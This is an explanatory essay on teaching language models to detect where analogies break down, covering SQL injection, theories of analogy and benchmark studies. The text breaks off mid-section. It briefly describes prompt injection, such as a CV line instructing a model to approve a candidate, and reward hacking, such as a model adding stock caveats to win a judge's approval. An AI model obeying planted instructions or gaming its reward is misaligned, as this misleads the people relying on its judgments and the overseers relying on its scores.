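# Training language models to notice where their own analogies break down

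## What it means for an analogy to break down

An argument by analogy supports a claim about one thing by comparing it with something more familiar. Lawyers, scientists and engineers argue this way, and so do large language models. The analogy breaks down when the two things differ on the point the conclusion depends on. A model that could notice this in its own arguments would look for such a difference and revise its answer if it found one. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run aimed at this skill, though researchers have worked on several parts of it.

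### The lock and the database

Suppose a programmer asks a model whether parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. The model answers that they are like a stronger lock on a door, which makes break-ins rarer, but that no lock keeps everyone out, so the fix is only partial.

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a field such as a login form, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own command, so the database runs the attacker's code.

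The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, uses the stock example of a program that looks up an account balance with a command ending in `WHERE user_name = '...'`. The program inserts the visitor's input between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a new condition. Because that condition is true for every row, the database returns every balance in the table.

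With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the whole command first, with a question mark where the name should go, and passes the visitor's text separately. Programmers call this *binding* the value. The database then searches for a user whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`, and presumably finds nobody.

The lock analogy is misleading here because a lock resists by degree, and a burglar with enough skill or a large enough crowbar gets past it. The database never reads a bound value as code, however clever the text is. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is just as firm on this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The fix is therefore complete for bound values, and the model was wrong to call it "only partial".

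The model's answer is a constructed example. No published model output with exactly this error has been found, but people argue in nearly the same way. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complains that whenever he discusses attacks on language models online, someone defends a 99% effective measure by saying that no security fix is certain to work. His counterexample is parameterised queries. Programmers sometimes forget to use them, but that is a failure to apply the fix, and Willison answers that once somebody reports the mistake, he can correct it and be fully protected again.

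Some programs let the visitor choose which table to search or which column to sort by, and a programmer cannot bind those names as parameters. Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues note in *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations* that existing tools leave programmers no choice but to paste such names into the command. For these programs, the claim that "parameterised queries make injection rarer but cannot end it" is true, but the lock analogy still gives the wrong reason. Injection remains possible because the protection never covered that part of the command, not because it gave way under pressure as a lock might.

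The wrong reason matters because it leads people to the wrong remedy. Someone thinking of locks will look for a stronger lock. OWASP recommends keeping the visitor's text out of that spot altogether. The program compares the request with a short list of permitted tables and inserts a name that the programmer wrote.

Models do sometimes give right answers with wrong reasons. In *Claude tries beam bending*, Dr. Drang (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet correctly calculated how far the tip of a loaded beam would sag, then gave a wrong explanation when the user asked for one. This example involved no analogy, but a grader who checked only the final answer would have missed the error, and would also pass the lock argument in the table-name case.

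### Names for the parts

The *source* of an analogy is the familiar case, here the lock, and the *target* is the case being reasoned about, here the parameterised query. The *mapping* pairs parts and relations in the source with those in the target, here the burglar with the attacker and picking the lock with crafting the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of the argument: the source and target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. In the example, the further feature is that the lock reduces break-ins without ending them.

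Any two things differ in countless ways, and most of the differences don't matter. A *harmless difference*, such as locks being made of metal and queries of text, leaves the support for the conclusion intact. A *critical difference* removes that support. The critical difference here is that enough force opens any lock, but no text turns a bound value into code.

Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. If the model had used the lock to argue that a programmer should install protection before the first attack, the analogy would have worked, because the difference between resisting by degree and resisting completely would not have mattered.

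*Analogy-checking* means looking for a critical difference and then keeping, narrowing or dropping the conclusion accordingly. In the database case, narrowing is usually right, because the fix is complete for bound values but table names need separate treatment. As the table-name case also shows, dropping an argument doesn't mean declaring its conclusion false.

Sometimes a model should leave an analogy alone. An older defence against SQL injection is *escaping*, in which the program marks the quotation marks in the visitor's text as ordinary characters and then pastes the text into the query. OWASP strongly discourages escaping and does not guarantee that it stops every attack. It is therefore reasonable to say, "Escaping is like a stronger lock: it makes injection rarer but cannot end it." This answer and the original form a *matched pair*, which is two nearly identical test items where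 the analogy holds in one and fails in the other. A model that objected to the escaping version, perhaps because locks are physical objects, would be raising a *false alarm*, which means reporting a critical difference in an analogy that is sound for its purpose.

### Explaining and arguing

Not every analogy is meant to prove something. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, distinguishes argumentative, explanatory and descriptive uses. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* mentions that teachers introduce the atom by comparing it to the solar system. In both, small bodies go round a central one. The class already accepts that atoms have this structure, and the comparison helps them picture it. If someone then reasons that planets must jump instantly from orbit to orbit because electrons do, they have turned the comparison into a bad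 argument.

*8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* says that someone who explains presumes the audience already agrees with the conclusion, while someone who argues presumes the audience might not. It also grants that one passage can do both, which makes a model's analogies hard to classify. "Parameterised queries are like a stronger lock" starts as an illustration for a beginner but ends up as the only support for a claim about security. A rough test is whether the conclusion still has support once the comparison is deleted. If it does, a critical difference between the things compared only makes the passage less clear, but otherwise it leaves the conclusion unsupported.

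### Detecting, locating, saying and concluding

"Noticing" that an analogy fails covers four things a model may do. It may *detect* the break, meaning that something inside it registers a problem with the comparison. It may *locate* the break by identifying which difference is critical. It may *report* the break in its answer. And it may *change its conclusion*.

Detecting that an analogy breaks down is very different from locating where it does. The forum post *Most Analogies Are Wrong* recalls a plant biology lecturer who told the class that a plant takes in and spends resources like a business or a bank, added that the analogy wasn't great, and asked why. Even knowing there was a problem, the class took a while to find the answer the lecturer wanted, which was that a plant deals in several currencies while a bank deals only in money.

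A language model can fall just short of that class by writing "Of course, no analogy is perfect." The sentence identifies no specific difference in the comparison and leaves the conclusion unchanged. It also isn't evidence that the model noticed a breakdown. As a commenter on the same post points out, every analogy ignores some differences, so a model can add the sentence to any analogy, good or bad, without examining it.

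There is limited evidence that a model can hold information that its answers don't show. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested open Llama 3 models on finding parallel phrases in sermons. They used a *probe*, a small program trained to read information out of a model's internal activity. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the probe reached 0.93, while the models reached only about 0.18 when asked directly. However, a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, so the probe may have relied on position rather than meaning. The task also didn't involve finding where a parallel fails.

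The gap between saying and concluding has a clearer illustration, again not an analogy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, asked models to score *critiques*, texts that argue against a stated position. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The critique objects that the belief premise already contains an "ought". That objection fails, because a report of what somebody believes is a factual report even when the belief is a moral one. (A better critique in the dataset finds the hidden "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true.)

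Three experts gave the weak critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9, even though it had noted in its written analysis that the premise "describes what someone believes", which is the fact that defeats the critique. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

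The best recorded example of all four steps together comes from people. *Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) recounts that the NCSC warned in 2023 that this might turn out to be the SQL injection of the future. In December 2025, David C argued on the agency's blog that the comparison had become dangerous. Parameterised queries keep instructions and data apart in a database, but a language model has no such division inside it, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

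This is the reverse of the lock mistake, which made a complete fix look partial. The comparison with SQL injection suggests that a problem with only partial fixes will get a complete one. The same fact about databases breaks both comparisons. David C's advice changed along with the diagnosis: developers should limit the damage a deceived model can do and, if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, consider not using a language model there at all.

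### How developers train a model

Whether a model does any of this depends partly on its training, which happens in stages.

*Pretraining* comes first. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Cooper and colleagues remark, the text presumably includes both good and bad reasoning. To predict it well, the model must be able to continue either kind.

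*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on a few hundred critiques with expert scores, so that the model's scores moved towards the experts'.

*Reinforcement learning from human preferences* trains a model on people's preferences instead of example answers. The model produces several responses, people pick the ones they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what people notice, so raters who enjoy a vivid analogy without checking it could reward one that breaks down.

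People cannot read every answer in a long training run, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict people's preferences and use its scores as the training signal. A *judge model* is a language model that scores text written by a model or a person. It becomes a reward model when its scores are used to train another model. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues report that judges do well on fairly simple matters such as chat quality but struggle with demanding reasoning. On one test split in the Qwen experiment, the untrained judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless; after fine-tuning, it gave none of them such a score. A model trained against a faulty judge may learn *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, if a judge gave higher scores to modest-sounding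 caveats, the model would soon add "no analogy is perfect" to every answer.

In *chain-of-thought reasoning*, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, instead of answering at once. The Qwen experiment compared the two by measuring how often a judge put two critiques in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting for more. Before any fine-tuning, writing out the reasoning cut Qwen's error only from 0.108 to 0.100, and cut the error of Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050. Extra steps give a model room to find a critical difference, but the model still has to use what it finds. Claude Opus 4 had written out its reasoning when it gave the Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9.

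## What theories of analogy tell a checker to look for

Writing out its reasoning helps a model check an analogy only if it examines the relevant similarities and differences. "Look for differences" is poor advice on its own, because most differences don't weaken the argument. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed theories about which similarities and differences matter in an argument by analogy, but not all of these theories would rule out the lock argument.

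### Why counting doesn't work

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count similarities and differences. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant. Logic textbooks still teach that more similarities strengthen an analogy and more differences weaken it, though they add that relevance matters too.

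Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, discusses a textbook example in which Lucy, who is choosing a car, expects a Chevrolet to get good mileage because her friend Tom's new one does. Both cars have padded steering wheels, vinyl upholstery, tinted windows and white paint, none of which affects mileage. Their weight, body shape and tyres do affect it.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy, borrows an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logic as "is congruent with". If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for congruent line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups. It would be absurd to think this makes congruent line segments any more likely to gather in groups, but a rule that only counts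 similarities would give the argument some credit.

Counting similarities would also make the lock argument look stronger. Locks and parameterised queries both protect something valuable, are both put in place before an attack, and both face intruders who keep trying. A model could keep adding to this list without finding the mistake.

### Hesse: reading across and reading down

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse arranged the similarities and differences between two things in a table. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, which compares the Earth (the source) with the Moon (the target) to consider whether humans live on the Moon. The known similarities, such as both being spherical, form the *positive analogy*. The known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral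 analogy* contains whatever is true of the source but unknown for the target, including the presence of humans.

A checker can read across the rows of such a table to compare the two cases, and down a column to see how the facts within one case depend on each other. The Moon's lack of an atmosphere counts against humans living there only because humans on Earth need air.

Here is the lock argument in the same form:

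| Lock | Parameterised query | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Stands between an intruder and something valuable | Does the same | Positive |
| Made of metal | Made of text | Negative |
| Gives way to enough force | Never lets a bound value run as code | Negative |
| Makes break-ins rarer without ending them | ? | Neutral |

In the left-hand column, the third row explains the fourth. Locks fail to end break-ins because they give way to enough force, and the metal they are made of does not explain that failure.

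Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. First, the two cases must share observable properties. Second, the relations within the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target. Third, no one can have shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties and causal relations. The lock argument fails the third requirement because the database lacks the causal relation that the argument's conclusion depends on.

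However, this requirement only covers differences that somebody has already established. A language model that puts a question mark in the third row, because it doesn't know how binding works or doesn't think of it, would accept the argument. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022) makes a related criticism. It examines the analogies that the economist Irving Fisher used to model money in 1911, and concludes that Hesse's account, which attributes the creative role of models to the neutral analogy, needs to pay more attention to the negative analogy.

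Requiring observable similarities has the opposite fault and excludes too much. Mathematicians argue by analogy between things nobody can observe, and a lock doesn't look much like software. A checker who enforced this rule would reject the sound comparison between a lock and escaping along with the unsound one.

Bartha also thinks that Hesse's requirement of a causal link is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and a sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so Franklin reasoned that it would probably attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but Bartha considers the argument plausible because the properties were strongly correlated.

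### Gentner: carrying a structure across

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposes a theory of how people understand analogies. It distinguishes *attributes*, which describe one object, from *relations*, which connect two or more. For example, "the sun is yellow" states an attribute, while "the planet revolves around the sun" states a relation. Some relations connect whole statements, as when the sun's pull *causes* the planet to revolve. Gentner calls these *higher-order* relations.

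To understand "an atom is like the solar system", a person first pairs the objects, the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Three rules then decide what to carry across:

1. Discard attributes. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
2. Try to keep relations. The electron revolves around the nucleus.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this the *systematicity principle*.

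The third rule explains why people carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" but not "the sun is hotter than the planet", although the two statements have the same form. Mass belongs to a system that also includes distance, attraction and revolution. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, but changing their temperatures would not alter the orbits.

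Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use the term *candidate inference* for a new claim about the target that a person reaches by completing the structure it shares with the source. The procedure is mechanical enough to write down. For the lock, the relevant piece of structure might be:

`CAUSE [EXCEEDS (burglar's skill, lock's strength), GETS-PAST (burglar, lock)]`

Replace the burglar with the attacker and the lock with the query:

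`CAUSE [EXCEEDS (attacker's skill, query's strength), GETS-PAST (attacker, query)]`

A parameterised query has no level of strength that skill could exceed, but the substitution doesn't show this, so the new line looks as plausible as the old one. The three rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their content, so a model can follow them all correctly and still wrongly conclude "only partial".

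Gentner acknowledges this in a footnote, where she writes that whether we finally accept an analogy depends on whether the claims it carries across are plausible, "but this is a separate matter". She had a good reason to separate interpreting an analogy from judging its plausibility. We can understand the sentence "Man bites dog" without finding it likely, and if people could carry across only what they already found plausible, analogies would never teach them anything new. Checking therefore has to come after projection and can't replace it.

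The preference for connected systems may even make the error more tempting. Gentner's systematicity principle favours causal chains over isolated facts, and the lock argument contains a causal chain. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults judge analogies to be more apt and more *sound* when the two cases share systematic relational structure.

Bartha's encyclopedia entry includes a case where that preference misleads. The argument is that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it shares more structure with Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. By the systematicity principle, the analogy therefore supports life on Mars today more strongly than life on ancient Mars. But cold hinders life, so the extra similarity should count against the conclusion.

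Later theories added the reasoner's purpose. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), which explains the psychology to language technology researchers, describes a theory by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard in which matching structure, similar meanings and relevance to the goal all shape a mapping. The paper then divides analogical reasoning into five processes: retrieving a comparison, mapping it, adjusting how one describes the two cases, abstracting a general pattern, and storing the result in memory. Evaluation isn't one of the five, although the paper mentions that it decides whether a retrieved match suits its use. A researcher who built a system from that list could easily leave out evaluation, which the lock argument needs.

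### Why alignment helps anyway

Mapping is still useful to a checker, because it makes some differences easier to see. In *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, Gentner and Markman start from the idea that people compare two things by lining up their parts. This reveals similarities, along with some differences that are connected to those similarities and some that aren't. For example, a car and a motorcycle both have wheels, and lining up the wheels makes it easy to notice that the car has four and the motorcycle has two. Psychologists call this an *alignable difference*. The car's boot lid is a *nonalignable difference*, because nothing on the motorcycle corresponds to it.

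This leads Gentner and Markman to the surprising prediction that people should find it easier to name differences between similar things than between dissimilar ones. Research on decisions also suggests that people give alignable differences more weight when choosing between options.

If the same holds for models, a checker should complete the mapping before it looks for differences. Once it has paired the lock with the query, it can compare how each one stops an intruder, which is plainly different. Without the mapping, it may report only that a lock is made of metal and a query is made of text.

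Besides checking the parts that alignment pairs up, a checker needs to look for important features of the target that the mapping left out. In one of Gentner's studies, people interpreted the comparison "A cigarette is like a time bomb." Suppose someone went on to argue that nobody would knowingly carry a time bomb, so smokers can't know that cigarettes are dangerous. The argument fails because cigarettes are addictive. A checker that only went through the paired parts would miss this, because nothing about a bomb corresponds to addiction.

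### Bartha: why does it follow in the source?

Bartha's own theory, the *articulation model* (2010), begins with the relations inside the source and sets two conditions. First, the source must contain a clear connection, which Bartha calls the *prior association*, between the known similarities and the further feature inferred in the target. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. He calls this the *potential for generalization*.

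Bartha's main example comes from geometry. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess by analogy that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha objects to Hesse's last requirement because rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that a geometer might call essential. What counts as essential depends on the argument. Here the prior association is the proof about rectangles, so the checker should find out what that proof uses.

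One short proof starts from the fact that the perimeter of a rectangle with sides *a* and *b* fixes the sum *a* + *b*. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the area *ab* is largest when the rectangle is a square. The proof relies on a fact about sums and products, so the checker needs to know whether a similar fact holds for boxes.

It does, because three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal. In a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the surface area fixes the sum *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. The product of these three terms is (*abc*)², the square of the volume, so the volume is largest when the terms are equal, which happens only in a cube. Here the check proves the guess, which is much more than Bartha's conditions require. They require only that no feature the proof relies on is known to lack a counterpart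 in three dimensions.

The same method works on the lock analogy. Locks reduce break-ins without ending them because each lock can withstand only so much, and some burglars can bring more. That connection could hold for a bound value only if some sufficiently clever text made the database run it as code, and no text does. The argument therefore fails at the second condition. The argument passes for escaping, which relies on the program neutralising every dangerous input, because an attacker may find one that it misses.

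A checker should ask for the mechanism that makes the lock fail. If the model answers the "why" by saying that locks are security measures and no security measure is perfect, it has replaced the analogy with the sweeping claim that Willison's counterexample refutes, although the answer sounds like an explanation.

### Walton: questions for an opponent

Douglas Walton studied how people argue with each other, and his approach suits a dialogue. He treats argument from analogy as a *scheme*, a standard pattern that comes with questions for testing it. For analogy, Walton lists three of these *critical questions*:

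- Are there differences between the cases that would undermine the similarity?
- Is the conclusion right even in the source?
- Is there a third case, also similar to the source, that leads to a different conclusion?

The lock argument passes the question about the source, because locks don't keep everyone out. The question about a third case raises a doubt. One such case is a clerk who copies whatever a visitor writes in the "name" box of a paper form into the "name" column of a ledger. If a visitor writes "show me everyone's balance", the ledger gets an odd name and nothing else happens. This comparison suggests that a complete fix is possible. A model that has produced both comparisons has to find out which one the database resembles, because the clerk example doesn't prove that the lock is the wrong comparison.

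The question about differences should expose the error, but a model can answer "yes, one is physical" and carry on. Macagno, Walton and Tindale use a similar list of four questions in *Analogical Arguments*, including whether there are "important differences" between the cases. They admit that the list gives no way to tell which differences are important.

Their remedy is to look for a category that includes both cases and justifies the conclusion. They take an example from the Roman philosopher Boethius, in which someone argues that cities shouldn't choose their rulers by lot, because nobody appoints a ship's pilot that way. The category that supports this argument is people who do skilled work that others depend on. Rulers and pilots are also both human beings, but that category is too broad to support a conclusion about lotteries.

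The lock analogy would justify "only partial" if bound parameters, like locks, belonged to a category something like "defences that enough effort can overcome", but they don't. Both are "security measures", but that category also includes measures that work completely, so belonging to it doesn't show that a defence is only partial. To sort the cases correctly, a model needs the same knowledge of databases that Bartha's method requires.

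Walton's best-known example shows how a difference can narrow a conclusion without defeating it. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine being kidnapped by music lovers and waking up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use the reader's kidneys for nine months. Most people think the reader may disconnect him, and Thomson argued that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy. Walton points out that the kidnapped person did nothing to bring the situation about, so the analogy applies only where the woman had no choice about becoming pregnant, as after rape. On his reading, the argument still has force in such cases but gives much less support to a general right to abortion.

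### Who has to defend the analogy?

These methods leave open whether an analogy's conclusion should stand when nobody has found a critical difference or shown that there isn't one.

*Most Analogies Are Wrong* puts the burden of justifying an analogy on the person who makes it, and says others have no duty to explain why it is bad. According to the post, a strong analogy goes through every step: the target is like the source, the source has some consequence, that consequence is like the one claimed for the target, and so the claim follows. Many real analogies go straight from the source's consequence to the conclusion and omit both claims of likeness, and the fault is often in those omitted claims.

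People who argue about AI risk make a related complaint that listeners mistake a vivid picture for a reason. For example, someone might compare an advanced AI to a chimpanzee raised by humans, which is charming when young but able to tear off its owner's face as an adult. The comparison shows that good behaviour now might not last. It does little to show that this is likely, because one could equally choose a golden retriever, which is also raised by people from infancy and usually stays friendly. Choosing the animal to suit the conclusion provides no evidence for it.

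Godden and Walton (2007), however, describe schemes as patterns that, when someone uses them successfully, create a presumption in favour of the conclusion and shift the burden of proof to the objector. Walton did not think this presumption was strong for arguments from analogy. *When Figurative Analogies Fail* (2010) quotes him and his co-authors calling argument from analogy "inherently weak".

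Another objection to strictness is practical. People who must justify a form of argument every time they use it will use it less, even where it would have helped. Newcomers to a subject would lose the most. A commenter on *Most Analogies Are Wrong* said that explaining something new to a person practically requires an analogy. The post's author called this a good point and conceded having had a narrower set of uses in mind. One suggested compromise is for the speaker to include a rival comparison and explain why the preferred one fits better, which amounts to answering Walton's question about a third case in advance.

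The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Godden and Walton grant the presumption only to a scheme that someone has used *successfully*. A model checking its own answer has no separate objector to take over the burden, so it needs a default. The sensible one seems to be to let an unchecked analogy suggest a conclusion, but not to state it flatly. If the programmer had read "The fix may be only partial, as with a lock", they would still have been misled a little, but they would have known there was something to look up.

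### Five questions for a checker

Put together, the theories support a short list of questions:

1. **What is the analogy supposed to show, and how firmly?** Walton and Hyra (2018) argue that identifying an argument's logical form isn't enough, and that one must also look at what the speaker is using it for. If the analogy only illustrates a point that has other support, the remaining questions matter much less.
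2. **Why does the conclusion hold in the source?** The answer should give a mechanism, a proof or at least a strong correlation.
3. **Does the same reason apply in the target?** The answer should cite a fact about the target itself.
4. **What would break the connection?** Look at the differences between the paired parts, at features of the target that have no partner, and at rival comparisons that lead elsewhere.
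5. **How much of the conclusion survives?** Keep it, narrow it, or look for other support.

The theorists would not all accept this list. Hesse would require a causal mechanism for the second question, and would reject Franklin's correlation. They also disagree about how much ignorance should count against an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. Mill apparently rejected the argument because we knew so little about what else might matter. In 1933 Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. A checker who follows Mill will raise more false alarms than one who follows Stebbing, but will let fewer bad analogies through, at least when they are modestly worded.

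Theorists disagree most deeply about whether analogies can be evaluated with a general list of checks. In *Analogy* (2011), the philosopher John Norton defends a "material theory of induction", which holds that no universal rule makes analogies work and that each one depends on particular facts about its subject. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops. That inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal schema, but objects that, if Norton is right, there are no useful criteria for evaluating most analogical arguments.

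Norton's view is a reason to doubt that this skill can be trained as a procedure. Answering the third question requires a fact about the target, which no method can supply. A model that doesn't know how a database treats a bound value could work carefully through all five questions and still approve the lock analogy.

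## Experiments on how models build, follow and distinguish analogies

Researchers can test reasoning separately from knowledge by using puzzles that need hardly any facts. Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter strings as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. If `a b c d` changes to `a b c e`, what should `i j k l` change to? Most people answer `i j k m`. They take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one", which requires knowing only the order of the alphabet.

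### The scrambled alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 matched or beat the students' average on most types of problem. The psychologists concluded that it seemed to have an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it for directly.

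GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text containing the alphabet in its usual order, so it might have been relying on familiar sequences. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by altering the alphabet. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new order above each problem. Anyone who understands "next letter" should be able to apply it to any order.

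One problem they discuss uses an alphabet that two earlier critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, had shuffled completely:

`xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse`

Here `b f z t` changes to `b f z n`. What should `p d i c` change to?

In the example, the first three letters stay the same and the last changes from `t` to `n`. In this alphabet `n` comes straight after `t`, so the rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after `c` is `s`, which gives `p d i s`. A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would see the last letter move back six places, but no letter comes six places before `c`.

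On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with unfamiliar ones. Yet GPT-4 made no mistakes when Lewis and Mitchell asked it only for the next letter in an altered alphabet. It could follow the altered order when that was the whole task, but often failed to do so when solving an analogy. The gap between people and the models was smaller on problems with an added complication, such as a second string in reverse order, because people found those hard too.

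Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the failures came from difficulty with counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and that language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it numbered the letters without being told to and performed about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse.

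Some of their problems involved jumps of two places. For example, `q a h v` changes to `q a h m`, so `k w b f` should change to `k w b t`. On one type of two-place problem, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the jump and treated the jump as one place, which fits the counting explanation.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, arguing that nobody needs to know that `b` is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet to see that `n` follows `t`. They also objected that Hofstadter had meant these puzzles to test general ideas such as "next", and had wanted to keep arithmetic out of them. The two sides largely agreed about the scores but disagreed about whether keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that happened to affect the results.

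Newer models have made part of this dispute obsolete. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each:

| Model | One-place problems | Two-place problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
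| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. The results from Long and colleagues show that a language model can apply a simple relation to an unfamiliar order almost without error, so the failures of 2023 and 2024 were not a permanent limit. The results don't settle the argument about counting, because Long and colleagues do not say whether the models could run code. They also used a single scrambled alphabet from a benchmark that was already public, so some models may have seen the problems in training.

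Most of the models struggled to repair a sequence with one wrong letter in it. On the two-place version, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable responses to an ambiguous question, so these scores may understate how well the models spot what doesn't fit.

Webb and colleagues give an example of such ambiguity from a sorting problem. In the shuffled alphabet above, `x k l y w` changes to `x y l k w`. The intended rule is "put the letters in order", which turns `h r q a j` into `j r q a h`. But "swap the second and fourth letters" explains the example equally well and gives `h a q r j`. Of GPT-4's errors with code, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, as did 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct.

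### Word analogies by models and people

Analogies between words have the same ambiguity. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) collected six models' completions of 846 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" and compared them with answers people had given in an earlier study. Another 390 people then rated completed analogies from 1 to 7 for how similar the two relationships were.

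Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people did, though by at most 0.18 of a point. Some model answers were rated higher than any human answer. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the models' answer "shock" scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

The average mostly reflects people's weaker answers. The most common answer to each problem made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models' responses, so people gave unusual answers much more often, and raters often disliked these. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model beat people and two did slightly worse. The settings for the four open models also kept them from choosing very unlikely words, which probably removed some bad answers. Models now seem to build short word analogies about as well as people do.

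Liu and colleagues also investigated what makes a completion good. An old theory represents each word as a point in space, and the relation between two words as the arrow from one to the other. In a good analogy the arrow from A to B matches the arrow from C to D, so the four points form a parallelogram:

D ≈ B − A + C

For "man is to woman as king is to what?", subtracting the position of "man" from that of "woman" and adding that of "king" should lead to a point near "queen", so that the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues placed the words using GloVe, an older system that derives a word's position from the words that appear near it in text. The more closely a model's answers fitted the parallelogram compared with people's answers, the greater the model's advantage in the ratings. Choosing a word that was merely close to the third word ("king" in this example) didn't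 help. Raters apparently rewarded the relation and not just an association between words.

This doesn't mean the models calculate parallelograms. The word positions that Liu and colleagues took from inside four of the models predicted the ratings less well than GloVe's did.

The answer to an analogy can depend on which relation the solver chooses. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", people tended to answer "author", while models tended to answer "subject". Both answers make sense because the person who writes a diary is also its subject. A model checking an argument by analogy would likewise have to determine which relation the conclusion depends on.

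### Stories that only look alike

Researchers can use stories to separate surface resemblance from shared structure. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, built 1,096 problems from short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. The task in each problem is to pick which of two stories is analogous to a given story. The correct one illustrates the same proverb as the given story, and the other illustrates a different proverb.

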